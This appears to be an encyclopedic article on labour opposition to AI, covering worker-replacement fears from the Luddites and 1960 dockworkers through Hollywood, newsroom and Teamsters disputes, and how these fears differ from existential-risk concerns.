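# Labour opposition to AI: the camps worried about worker replacement, and how their concerns differ from existential-risk concerns

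## Background: fear of replacement and fear of extinction

Labour opposition to AI is resistance by workers, their unions and their political allies to employers' use of artificial intelligence (AI) in place of people. It takes the form of contract clauses, strikes, bills and street protests. Most of the people involved want a say in how employers introduce the technology, and payment or protection for those who lose out because of it, though a few want to abolish it.

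The AI safety movement, which is separate from the labour camps, works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, including human extinction. Its researchers and campaigners often criticise the same companies that unions do, and sometimes attend the same protests. But the two groups mean different things by "danger" and can disagree about nearly everything else.

### Two fears

Worker replacement, or displacement, means the loss of a job because an employer uses a machine instead. The term also covers tasks or pay lost in jobs that remain, and hiring that never happens. For example, an insurer that keeps all its claims handlers but uses a machine instead of taking on trainees has replaced workers.

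Existential risk is a much narrower idea than "very bad outcome". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) reserved the term for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as "endurable" rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. By this standard, ten years of mass unemployment would be a disaster but not an existential one.

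In the case of AI, the danger people usually have in mind is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some call it implausible, according to a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

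The report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside software that fabricates information or produces flawed code, and lists effects on the labour market under "systemic risks". Separating them makes sense because either can happen without the other. A perfectly obedient AI could still replace a bookkeeper by doing the accounts well when an employer tells it to. A laboratory could also lose control of a dangerous system that it built only for its own research and that took nobody's job. Evidence for one fear is therefore not automatically evidence for the other, and a remedy for one may not address the other. Some researchers do connect them, arguing that replacement on a large enough scale would itself cause people to lose their hold over society, but that connection requires a further argument.

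### The Luddites

The fear of replacement is far older than computers. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes the Luddites, the most famous people to hold it, as artisans, mostly skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North. They attacked machines when employers used them, with less-skilled labour, to drive down wages and make inferior goods. Historians have tried to correct the Luddites' reputation for hating technology.

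The trouble began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames. They objected that the hosiers who employed them were using wide frames to make cheap fabric, then cutting and sewing it into stockings, whereas a proper stocking came off the frame in one piece. They also objected that the hosiers were hiring "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. In February 1811, knitters broke into shops and pulled the jack wires out of wide frames, which disabled the frames without wrecking them. On 11 March, in the village of Arnold, they began smashing the frames, and the name of "Ludd", a mythical leader, first appeared.

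Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces a declaration of 1 January 1812, signed from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". The knitters threatened to destroy frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose workers were not paid the prices earlier agreed with their masters, and frames whose workers were paid in anything other than coin of the realm. The threat did not extend to frames that made sound goods at the agreed rate, paid in coin.

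Besides breaking machines, the Luddites petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials and industrialists, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Talks with the hosiers in December 1811 failed to restore wages. The law barred workers from forming unions, and the workshops lay too far apart for a large strike. Workers in Britain who lacked these options had attacked machines instead for over a century, a tactic Binfield describes with the historian E. J. Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot".

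The state responded with troops, spies and executions. A special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Frame breaking resumed in 1814 and, in Leicestershire, in the autumn of 1816, then died out. Binfield argues that war, a trade blockade and the price of food hurt workers' livelihoods more than machines did. Luddism faded partly because of repression and partly because the government lifted the trade restrictions, food grew cheaper, and employers made some concessions on wages and the use of machines. His account therefore does not support the conclusion that resistance to machines always fails. Binfield also objects to any use of the word "Luddite" outside its own time.

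### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

A century and a half later, dockworkers on the US West Coast had a legal union with a coast-wide contract, which the knitters had lacked. They also had work rules that kept many men employed. The rules limited sling loads of many goods to 2,100 pounds. Each hatch had a gang of eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked. When cargo arrived on a pallet, dockworkers had to set it down on the pier and move it to another pallet before loading it onto the ship.

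On 18 October 1960 the union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, agreed to give up most of this. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, published the text as the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). The agreement let employers "change methods of work" and "utilize labor-saving devices", and they no longer had to hire men they did not need.

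In return, the employers paid into a fund: $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already collected, or $29 million in all. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the terms. The fund made up a man's weekly pay if machines cut his hours below a set level, but not if a slump in trade did. It also paid for early retirement and for extra death and disability benefits, and the settlement banned layoffs caused by automation.

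The guarantees covered only "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition". Employers could not dismiss those men because of a machine, but they did not have to replace the men who retired. The union had thus protected existing workers while accepting that the number of jobs would fall.

Some members saw this at once, and over a third voted against the deal, according to Carlsson's critical history, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a dockworker himself, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier one had handed on. In *B Men and Automation*, a hostile but specific account, Weir (1967) complained that the bargain left some workers out. "B men", a permanent second tier of dockworkers, paid union dues but had no vote, and took the dirtiest and heaviest work left over. They got nothing from the fund, and neither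 did the casuals below them or the younger men who became full members after 1960. Carlsson puts the industry's savings over the contract at about $200 million, roughly seven times what the workers received.

Trade boomed in the 1960s, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the feared loss of hours had not come when the contract ended in 1966, and $13 million was left unspent in the fund. The union shared it out as bonuses of $1,200 a man, and the next contract dropped the weekly guarantee. But containers still cut the dock labour on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*. In 1971 the dockworkers struck and closed the coast's ports for a total of 134 days. The labour statistics office's *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* put the container, which had "sharply reduced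 work opportunities", at the centre of the dispute. The strikers won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for B men.

The 1960 bargain was a good deal for the men on the register at the time, but it shut out those who might have followed them onto the docks, who had no vote on it. Decades later, the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* reported that containers had eliminated thousands of union jobs, and that the remaining dockworkers were among the best-paid manual workers in the country, earning about $80,000 to more than $150,000 a year.

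The knitters objected to frames, and the dockworkers to cranes, because the machines did what their owners wanted. Neither group feared that a machine would slip out of its owner's control.

### What unions can do, and for how many

Unions still have the tools that the dockworkers used. They can bargain for a collective agreement, a binding contract with one or more employers. They can strike, or threaten to, which puts pressure on employers to agree. And they can lobby for laws, which also cover people who have no union.

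All of this now happens over AI. The magazine Nonprofit Quarterly reported in August 2026 that a database at the University of California, Berkeley, held nearly 100 contract provisions on AI. The most consistent demand is a modest one, that employers tell workers before introducing an AI system. Many contracts also require human oversight of AI or limit the use of software to monitor and discipline staff. UNITE HERE, a union of about 300,000 hospitality workers, has agreements that require employers to notify it and negotiate before they introduce AI that affects its members, and to support those who lose their jobs. This support includes severance pay because, as Ben Begleiter, one of the union's leaders, told the magazine, "we're never going to save every job". The union has also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to design AI tools around what hotel and restaurant staff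 want. In politics, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, published eight principles in October 2025, including transparency, retraining and guardrails against harmful uses.

"Anti-AI" is a poor label for most labour opposition to AI. It is closer to the 1960 longshore agreement on mechanization than to the Luddite raids of 1811, because workers accept that the technology will be introduced and negotiate over notice, oversight and money.

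The larger difficulty is that unions represent a small share of American workers. In 2025 they represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers, or 11.2 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Union members made up 10.0 per cent of workers, about half the 20.1 per cent of 1983. The membership rate was 32.9 per cent in the public sector and 5.9 per cent in the private sector.

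The breakdown by industry gives even less reason to hope that unions will settle the matter. Membership was 0.8 per cent in finance, 1.2 per cent in insurance and 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that AI will automate tasks above all in knowledge work, which is what people in those industries do. Among workers aged 16 to 24, whose first jobs are most in question, membership was 4.7 per cent. Union contracts sometimes affect workers they don't cover. Lisa Kresge, who studies the subject at Berkeley, points out that standards won in bargaining have often become law, or the terms on which other employers compete for staff. But that takes years and requires a strong contract to begin with.

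Unions also disagree about whom they serve. *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* (Arnet, 2026) distinguishes some long-standing views. One, known as business unionism, holds that a union looks after the wages and conditions of its own members, so an electricians' union can welcome an AI boom that a writers' union dreads. Another holds that an electrician and a programmer belong to the same class and share one fight. Arnet, a philosopher, thinks neither view is simply mistaken, because the same person has one interest as an electrician and another as someone who lives by wages. While both views have followers, labour is unlikely to take a single position on AI.

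### How soon, and how many new jobs

Forecasts conflict on how much workers have to fear from AI. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sorts the debate into three loose groups based on two questions: when will AI reliably complete many work tasks, and how strong are the forces that create new jobs?

| Group | When AI does many work tasks reliably | New jobs | Examples |
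|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Too few to make up for the losses | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; Anton Korinek, economist |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | A moderate number, as workers shift to supervising AI and to tasks that complement it | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists; Daron Acemoglu, economist |
| Excited | Views vary | Many | Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, investors; David Autor, economist |

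Those who are alarmed expect AI to become able to do the great majority of tasks in most office professions, employers to adopt it fast and lay people off, and too little new work to appear to absorb them. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Tawil illustrates the lack of new work with the supermarket checkout. When a store replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant, productivity per worker rises but employment falls, because shoppers do not buy four times as many groceries.

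Patient observers doubt the first two links. They argue that AI systems still fail at long and complex tasks, and fail unpredictably, so even a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may need someone to check all of its work. Old software, licensing rules, questions of liability and the habits of large organisations also slow the adoption of good systems. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Claims about what AI systems can do go out of date quickly because each new model tests them again, but the argument about organisations does not depend on any particular model.

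The excited dispute the last link. When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it. When it makes them richer, they spend the money on other things, many of which need human work or company, and new kinds of firm appear. Within this group, Andreessen thinks markets will deliver all this unaided, but Autor calls his own hopeful picture "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible", and says it depends on how society develops and uses AI. In the past, rising productivity has sometimes led to more jobs and sometimes to fewer. Farming grew so productive in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that demand could not keep up, and farm employment collapsed.

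Tawil accepts that all three groups could be partly right, or right at different times, with slow adoption followed by a sudden shock after some breakthrough. The scheme is less useful for understanding labour opposition, however, because it covers economists, executives, investors and researchers but not workers' movements, most of which would fit it badly.

One reason is that the second question concerns totals. If AI destroys a million jobs and creates two million, the excited have won the argument, but a fifty-year-old claims handler whose skills nobody wants may still be out of work for good. Tawil himself cites research showing that telephone operators in the 1930s and factory workers hit by Chinese competition struggled to find new jobs and went on to worse lives. A union answers to people like these, whatever happens to the national total. Another reason is that we can learn little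 about people's politics from their forecasts. Tawil cites both Amodei, who sells the technology, and the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, a fierce critic of the AI companies, as holding the same alarmed view.

The scheme also shows that the two fears overlap on how capable AI will become and how soon. Both questions matter a great deal to people worried about extinction, but the number of new jobs that will appear is irrelevant to their concern.

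### Five questions for the cases

Since forecasts alone will not separate the camps, it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. What harm do people fear, and to whom? It may be the loss of their own jobs, lower pay across a trade, a generation that never gets hired, or the death of everyone. The dockworkers' agreement is a reminder to ask who falls outside the circle of protection.

2. How capable must AI be to cause the harm? For replacement the bar can be surprisingly low. The wide frames of 1811 made worse stockings than the knitters did, and still undercut them. Someone can therefore think poorly of AI and expect it to cost jobs, without any contradiction. Loss of control on a scale that threatens humanity requires far abler systems.

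3. Who is to blame? Candidates include the employer who buys the system, the company that builds it, the investors behind both, and the government that lets them proceed. Unions tend to start with the employer, because that is who sits across the table. People who fear extinction look mainly at the developers.

4. What is the remedy? Camps ask for notice, a human in the driving seat, payment, a share of the gains, delay or a ban. Some of these pull against each other. Severance pay assumes that the machine arrives, and a ban that it does not.

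5. Would alignment remove the harm? Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If the fear is loss of control, success at alignment would remove much of it. If the fear is replacement, it would remove none, and might make things worse, because a dependable system is a better substitute for an employee than an erratic one. There is a complication in the word itself. The writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whom ASIS International quotes, call a system misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". An AI that empties an office on its owner's orders is aligned with the owner. Whether it is aligned with society is something the owner and the staff will probably not agree on.

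## Writers, actors and journalists: contract limits on AI

Screenwriters, actors and journalists have some of the most detailed contract limits on AI in the United States. Their unions assume that employers will use AI, and they bargain over when employers can use it, whose permission they need and how much they must pay. Like most unions, they take their demands to employers first.

The harm they fear does not require very capable AI. A studio could have a chatbot write a bad script and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite, or scan an extra once and never hire her again. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) referred to an "existential threat" facing actors, meaning a threat to their profession. Alignment would not remove that threat, because actors are worried about a synthetic actor that does exactly what the director asks. SAG-AFTRA's contracts deal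 with work, but the actors' union has also backed measures on catastrophic risk: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed, and the Pro-Human Declaration.

### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA each negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 the writers proposed a ban on using AI to write or rewrite their material. The studios rejected it and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes, Studios Can Use AI*. AI was a major factor in the writers' strike that began on 2 May, according to *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. The strike lasted 148 days, until 27 September.

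Actors struck on 14 July and stayed out for 118 days. They also wanted better pay and residuals, the fees they earn when a studio shows their work again.

### What the writers won

The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, sets out the 2023 terms, which still apply. The central term is that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces can be "literary material", the contract's name for the writing that earns pay and credit.

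Fixing another person's script normally earns a writer less than writing a new one, and gives a weaker claim to the credit. But if a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires someone to fix it, the contract does not count the AI script as an earlier draft. The person who fixes it is the first writer, and the studio must pay accordingly. Studios may still generate scripts, but doing so no longer saves them money on the writer.

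A company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. It cannot make a writer use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent. "This is us being open to the future," one writer said in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*. He added that every writer he knew loathed the technology.

The guild reserved the right to argue that using scripts to train AI systems breaks the contract or the law, but it did not win payment for that use.

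### What the actors won

Unlike writers, actors risk having a studio copy their faces and voices. Their 2023 contract distinguishes digital replicas, which copy a recognisable person, from synthetic performers, which look human but do not resemble any identifiable person and are not voiced by a human.

The actors' deal has strict rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. Its memorandum, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), requires a producer to give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning her, or to tell her when she is hired if there is less time than that. She must sign a separate, conspicuous consent clause, and time spent being scanned counts as work. If the producer uses the replica in scenes she would otherwise have played in person, it must estimate in good faith how many days she would have needed and pay her for them at her daily rate or the union minimum,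 whichever is higher, plus residuals.

An actor who works one day on set, and whose replica is used for scenes that would have taken another four, generally gets five days' pay. The make-up artist and the driver who would have worked on those four days get nothing, because the actors' contract does not cover them.

A producer who wants to use the replica in a different film must ask and bargain again. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains that producers cannot obtain blanket consent, and cannot ask for consent to later uses at the time of hiring, except for planned series such as a trilogy. The timing matters because an actor who wants a job is in a poor position to refuse. When a member asked whether a producer could turn away someone who would not agree to a replica, SAG-AFTRA wrote, "The short answer is yes." Refusing and still being hired probably takes bargaining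 power that stars have and newcomers lack.

Extras, or background actors, got something closer to job protection. The contract covers a set number of extras for each scene, and studios may not use digital replicas to avoid hiring them. Beyond that number, studios can fill the crowd digitally.

The 2023 terms on synthetic performers were much weaker. A producer had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any", so the producer might pay nothing. Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the union, wanted the contract to state that anyone playing a human character must be human. She pointed out in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language* that the writers and directors had each won a definition of their job as a human one. Discontent over AI was one reason 22 per cent of the vote went against the deal, a figure The New Republic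 reported.

### The 2026 contracts

Both unions negotiated again in 2026, without striking, and both accepted a term of four years instead of the usual three.

The writers' new contract runs to 1 May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and adds one requirement. A company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows based on them, to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including any remuneration for writers", but the company doesn't have to pay. Whether developers need a licence at all is for the courts to decide under copyright law.

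Health insurance was a more urgent problem for writers than AI. The industry had contracted, leaving fewer jobs, while the cost of care had risen steeply. The 2026 contract should bring the health fund at least $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* suggests that members traded AI enforcement for this. The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* describes a narrower trade, in which the union's negotiators accepted the contract's fourth year to get the health money. Either way, AI had to compete with other needs, and a union that can win only so much from one negotiation may reasonably put health insurance first.

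The actors won more on AI. The table draws on the 2023 memorandum and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which covers the terms of the July 2026 to June 2030 contract.

| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica built from ordinary footage, with no scan | Outside the main definition, which required the actor's "physical participation" | Same protection as a scanned replica |
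| Replica of an actor who is not working on the film | Consent, with pay open to negotiation and no minimum | At least the union's day rate, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | No such rule | Not allowed where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
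| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice, and bargaining over payment "if any" | Notice and bargaining on a strict schedule, a test of "significant additional value", and damages for breaking the rules |

The actors got much the same terms on AI training as the writers: notice of a licence and a meeting about it on request. The directors' guild followed with its own contract. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that acts for employers, says in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* that this contract strengthens directors' control over AI-generated footage and makes employers fund a programme to teach directors new skills.

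Synthetic performers became a subject of debate in 2025 after publicity about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand what the industry called a "Tilly Tax", which would require producers who used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned for the role. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider it because they had not yet used synthetic performers and did not want to write rules for a hypothetical. The two sides agreed on the "significant additional value" test instead.

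Members approved the contract in early June. The yes vote was 91.4 per cent on a turnout of 19.3 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only about 18 per cent of eligible members therefore voted for the deal.

### One film, from notice to arbitration

Suppose a studio is making a thriller and wants an AI-generated woman to play a mountain guide who falls into a crevasse.

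The guide looks human, resembles no identifiable actor and has a machine-made voice, so she is a synthetic performer in a human role and the rule applies. If the studio hired an actor to voice her, she would no longer fit the definition. If she were an ice demon, the rule would not apply either, because studios have long used computers to create non-human characters. If the producer typed a real actor's name into the system to give the guide that actor's eyes, and viewers could recognise them, the 2023 contract would require the actor's consent.

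Next, the studio notifies SAG-AFTRA and the two sides bargain. The studio has to show that the synthetic guide brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. It might argue that the fall is too dangerous for a person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the union would then press the producer on why a replica couldn't do it. The studio could hire an actor for the part and use her replica for the fall. She would then be paid and could refuse. The studio would have a better case if the guide were an artificial being in the story, an example Crabtree-Ireland also mentions.

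The contract does not define "significant additional value", so it does not expressly exclude savings for the studio. But the value has to be to the motion picture, and saving money does not obviously make a film better.

If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge who can award damages. The 2026 contract allows damages greater than what an actor would have earned, but it does not state how much greater. If damages were capped at an actor's pay, a studio could ignore the rule and, even if it lost the case, pay no more than it would have paid an actor.

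Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which is awkward for a production that has already booked its stages and crew. Studios can't be sure of the result, and he thinks "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". Critics inside the union think the test is too vague to hold up and expect studios to push its limits. Both views remain plausible until arbitrators have decided some cases, and the first few rulings will probably matter more than the test's wording.

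### How long the limits last

Under the 2023 contract, an arbitrator can award only money when a studio breaks the AI clauses, and the 2026 summary also mentions only damages. A studio willing to pay can therefore keep a synthetic performer in its film. The contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so a producer that hasn't signed could make a film with no actors.

New technology can also make a contract's wording out of date. In 2023 the main definition of a replica required the actor's "physical participation", which made sense when studios had to scan the actor. Studios later became able to build replicas from footage already shot for the film. The unions and studios closed this gap in 2026, but only because the contract was up for renewal. If a similar gap opens in 2027, actors may have to wait until 2030 to close it, and they will not be able to strike over AI before then,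 as RedShark News points out.

The test for synthetic performers may remain effective for longer than its critics fear, because it compares them with AI replicas of actors. Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction" between what replicas and synthetics can do. If both improve together, the test will not become easier for synthetic performers to pass. The greater danger is that an arbitrator will accept lower cost as a form of value, since using a replica means paying an actor. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, defended the loose wording on different grounds, telling TheWrap that it lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology changes and write a firmer rule in the next contract if they need one.

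### The argument about inevitability

All of this assumes that AI is coming and that actors can only negotiate over how. Emma May and Britt Paris of Rutgers University think this assumption was damaging. Their study, *Dis/engaging the "common sense" of AI*, compared the language of SAG-AFTRA's communications, official documents and press coverage around the 2023 strike. It found that technology companies and the news media had made AI's effects on daily life seem inevitable, and that this "common sense" shaped the bargaining. Paris says the assumption leaves workers weaker than they need to be in dealing with AI.

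May and Paris also blame the law. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but may refuse to discuss "permissive" subjects, and it is unclear which category AI falls into. May and Paris want AI and other technology to count more broadly as permissive subjects, so that workers have more say in how employers introduce them. That seems a modest remedy, since employers could still refuse to bargain over them.

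Bateman's complaint is good evidence for their main argument. The same studios agreed that year that writers and directors must be human, so actors could perhaps have won a similar definition. But studios had been altering and copying performers with computers for years, as the actors' contract acknowledges, so they had more to lose from a strict rule.

The writers' strike fits the argument less well. The guild opened negotiations by asking for a ban on AI writing, so it did not treat AI as inevitable then. It held out for 148 days and still had to settle for rules on pay and credit. This suggests that, at least for writers, the studios' bargaining power limited the outcome more than any belief about the future did. A study of language can show that people talked as if AI were inevitable, but not what they would have won by talking differently. Still, the assumption that AI is inevitable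 is easy to find. TheWrap's report on the 2026 deal said that the "AI genie" was out of the bottle and that no union could negotiate a ban.

### Newsrooms

Journalists bargain employer by employer, and some are still trying to get a first contract. On 8 April 2026, staff at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, struck for 24 hours. Their union represents roughly 150 people and had been negotiating since December 2023, according to Poynter (2026). Members wanted job security, better pay and restrictions on replacing jobs with AI. More than 92 per cent of those voting had authorised a strike, and nearly everyone voted, according to The Objective's *Workers at nation’s largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike*.

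The strikers were not responding to mass replacement. Agnel Philip, who chairs the union unit, told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Fighting the Machine*, 2026) that ProPublica had so far been conservative with AI. He wanted "a seat at that table" while managers were still deciding how to use it. Tyson Evans, a ProPublica executive, saw the same uncertainty as a reason not to make promises in a contract lasting several years, because it was "just too soon" to know where the tools would end up.

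The New York Times takes a similar position. Its editorial principles already forbid the newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but managers refused its union's request to put human oversight in the contract because they want flexibility as the technology changes. A company can rewrite its principles whenever it likes, but it needs the union's agreement to change a contract.

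Newsroom contract clauses on AI typically cover advance notice and bylines. The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude model to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. Unions at several of its papers have filed grievances alleging that the company broke clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes. At the Sacramento Bee, whose contract includes AI terms, reporters withhold their bylines from the repackaged stories. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," said Ariane Lange, a reporter there. At the non-union Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, such stories carry the reporter's byline and a note that AI assisted.

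A byline clause protects a reporter's reputation, but the Bee still publishes the stories. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, worry that if they withhold their names they will fall behind in page views, which managers track. On 26 May, union members at the Statesman joined colleagues at four McClatchy papers in Washington state in a one-day strike, partly over AI. OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026) reports that the Washington union has 31 members.

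Politico's journalists got a stronger result. Managers there introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made errors. The union forced managers into arbitration, and they dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. The union used its contract clause to get the tools removed, which the Hollywood contracts cannot do. However, the tools were easy to object to because they were inaccurate. Better AI would be harder to oppose on those grounds, and managers would be more tempted to use it in place of reporters.

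Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, have a contract clause requiring that AI support workers and not replace them. Their employer must also notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools.

### Workers without a contract

The NewsGuild, the main union for American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. But by Axios' count, about 130 million American workers have no union to negotiate such terms. For them, the Centre Daily Times is a more relevant example than the Sacramento Bee, because their employers can introduce the same tools without asking anyone.

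As Lisa Kresge pointed out, standards won in union contracts can spread to such workers. Weak standards can spread too. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, warned in the Columbia Journalism Review that contracts giving journalists no say over AI could quickly become the standard. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks Congress could easily turn union rules into federal law if it had the will. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute supports several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the No Fakes Act. Its head, Lauren McFerran, describes federal progress so far as "baby steps" and blames the industry's spending on lobbying.

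## Drivers, dockworkers and car workers: keeping people on the job

Writers and actors mostly bargained over what a studio must pay when it uses AI. Many drivers, dockworkers and car workers want a rule that keeps a person in the cab, at the crane or on the assembly line. Most assume the machines work or soon will. Those with a strong union seek this rule in their contracts, and the others need a law.

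### The Teamsters' human operator

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a union of about 1.3 million people, including lorry and parcel van drivers. It wants laws requiring a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles. Its president, Sean O'Brien, has called for a federal rule requiring a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*.

Self-driving companies employ safety drivers during testing, who sit behind the wheel and take over if the software makes a mistake. Once a company trusts the software, it removes the driver and saves the wages. The Teamsters' bills would require companies to keep the safety driver permanently.

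The union gives two reasons for this. Jack Maier, who drives a parcel van in Massachusetts, told the Revere Journal (*Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars*, 2025) that he knows a child may follow a ball into the street, and that no robotaxi can match a person's split-second decisions. Tom Mari, who leads the union's Boston branch, argued in a Teamsters statement (2025) that companies invest in the technology only to "get rich by destroying the livelihoods of millions of workers". Maier's argument depends on the software driving worse than he does, but Mari's becomes stronger as the software improves, because it depends on the software being good enough to take his members' jobs.

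So far the union has been better at stopping bills than at passing them. By early May 2026, labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had blocked proposals in at least eight states that year, including New York and Virginia, that would have helped self-driving companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). A Teamsters spokesman said the union would oppose any bill it considered dangerous that lacked a requirement for a human operator and a right for local communities to set their own rules.

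### California's trucks

California's legislature twice passed a Teamsters-backed bill requiring a trained operator behind the wheel of any self-driving truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds (Teamsters, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one version in 2023 and another in 2024. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025. *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, an August 2025 Understanding AI article opposing the union's campaign, praises both governors, who are Democrats, for resisting an ally of their party.

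California's cities have little say over self-driving vehicles because the state regulates them. In 2023 San Francisco's supervisors could not stop Waymo's taxis, but they unanimously refused the company a 44-space car park. A retired Teamster had appealed against the permit, fearing that Waymo would later use the site for robot deliveries. Waymo said the car park was for employees' cars. A few months later, a state commission let the company sell driverless rides across the city.

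The dispute over trucks then moved to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. New rules let companies test self-driving trucks on public roads from April 2026, and Kodiak, a truck developer, received the first permit in August, according to Herger (2026), in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. On 5 August, Teamsters California (2026) announced a lawsuit accusing the department of getting around laws it must follow. The dispute will continue after Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

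The union's announcement was about protecting the public from dangerous trucks, but much of the coverage was about jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the union believes the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. The headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that number. Both numbers are better read as counts of the people who might be exposed than as forecasts, because how many lose their jobs, and when, depends on how fast companies buy the trucks.

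The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, accuses the union of abandoning a long record of adapting to new technology. The record is real, but it is a weak guide to this case because the lorries that replaced horses still needed drivers.

### Massachusetts and Boston

Massachusetts lawmakers considered two rival bills in 2025. The Teamsters' bill, S.2393, would require a human safety driver in every self-driving vehicle. The industry's bill, H.3634, would allow driverless taxis under state rules. Even the industry's bill would require a safety driver in vehicles over 10,000 pounds, a requirement Newsom had vetoed in California.

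In July 2025, Boston's city councillors questioned Waymo, which had been mapping the city with safety drivers on board, for four hours. Councillor Enrique Pepén said his main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods of so many people". Councillor Julia Mejia objected to the company calling its software a driver.

Councillors then proposed an ordinance that would require the city to study how self-driving cars would affect rideshare drivers' jobs, and would bar companies from operating the cars until the study was finished (Claims Journal, 2025). An advisory committee would then recommend whether to allow the cars at all. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the plan, the committee would have to include the Teamsters and three other labour organisations. If the mayor then issued permits, each would require a human safety operator in the car.

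A Waymo spokesman said Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside. The council postponed its vote, and in October 2025 the chair of the committee reviewing the proposal said it needed more work.

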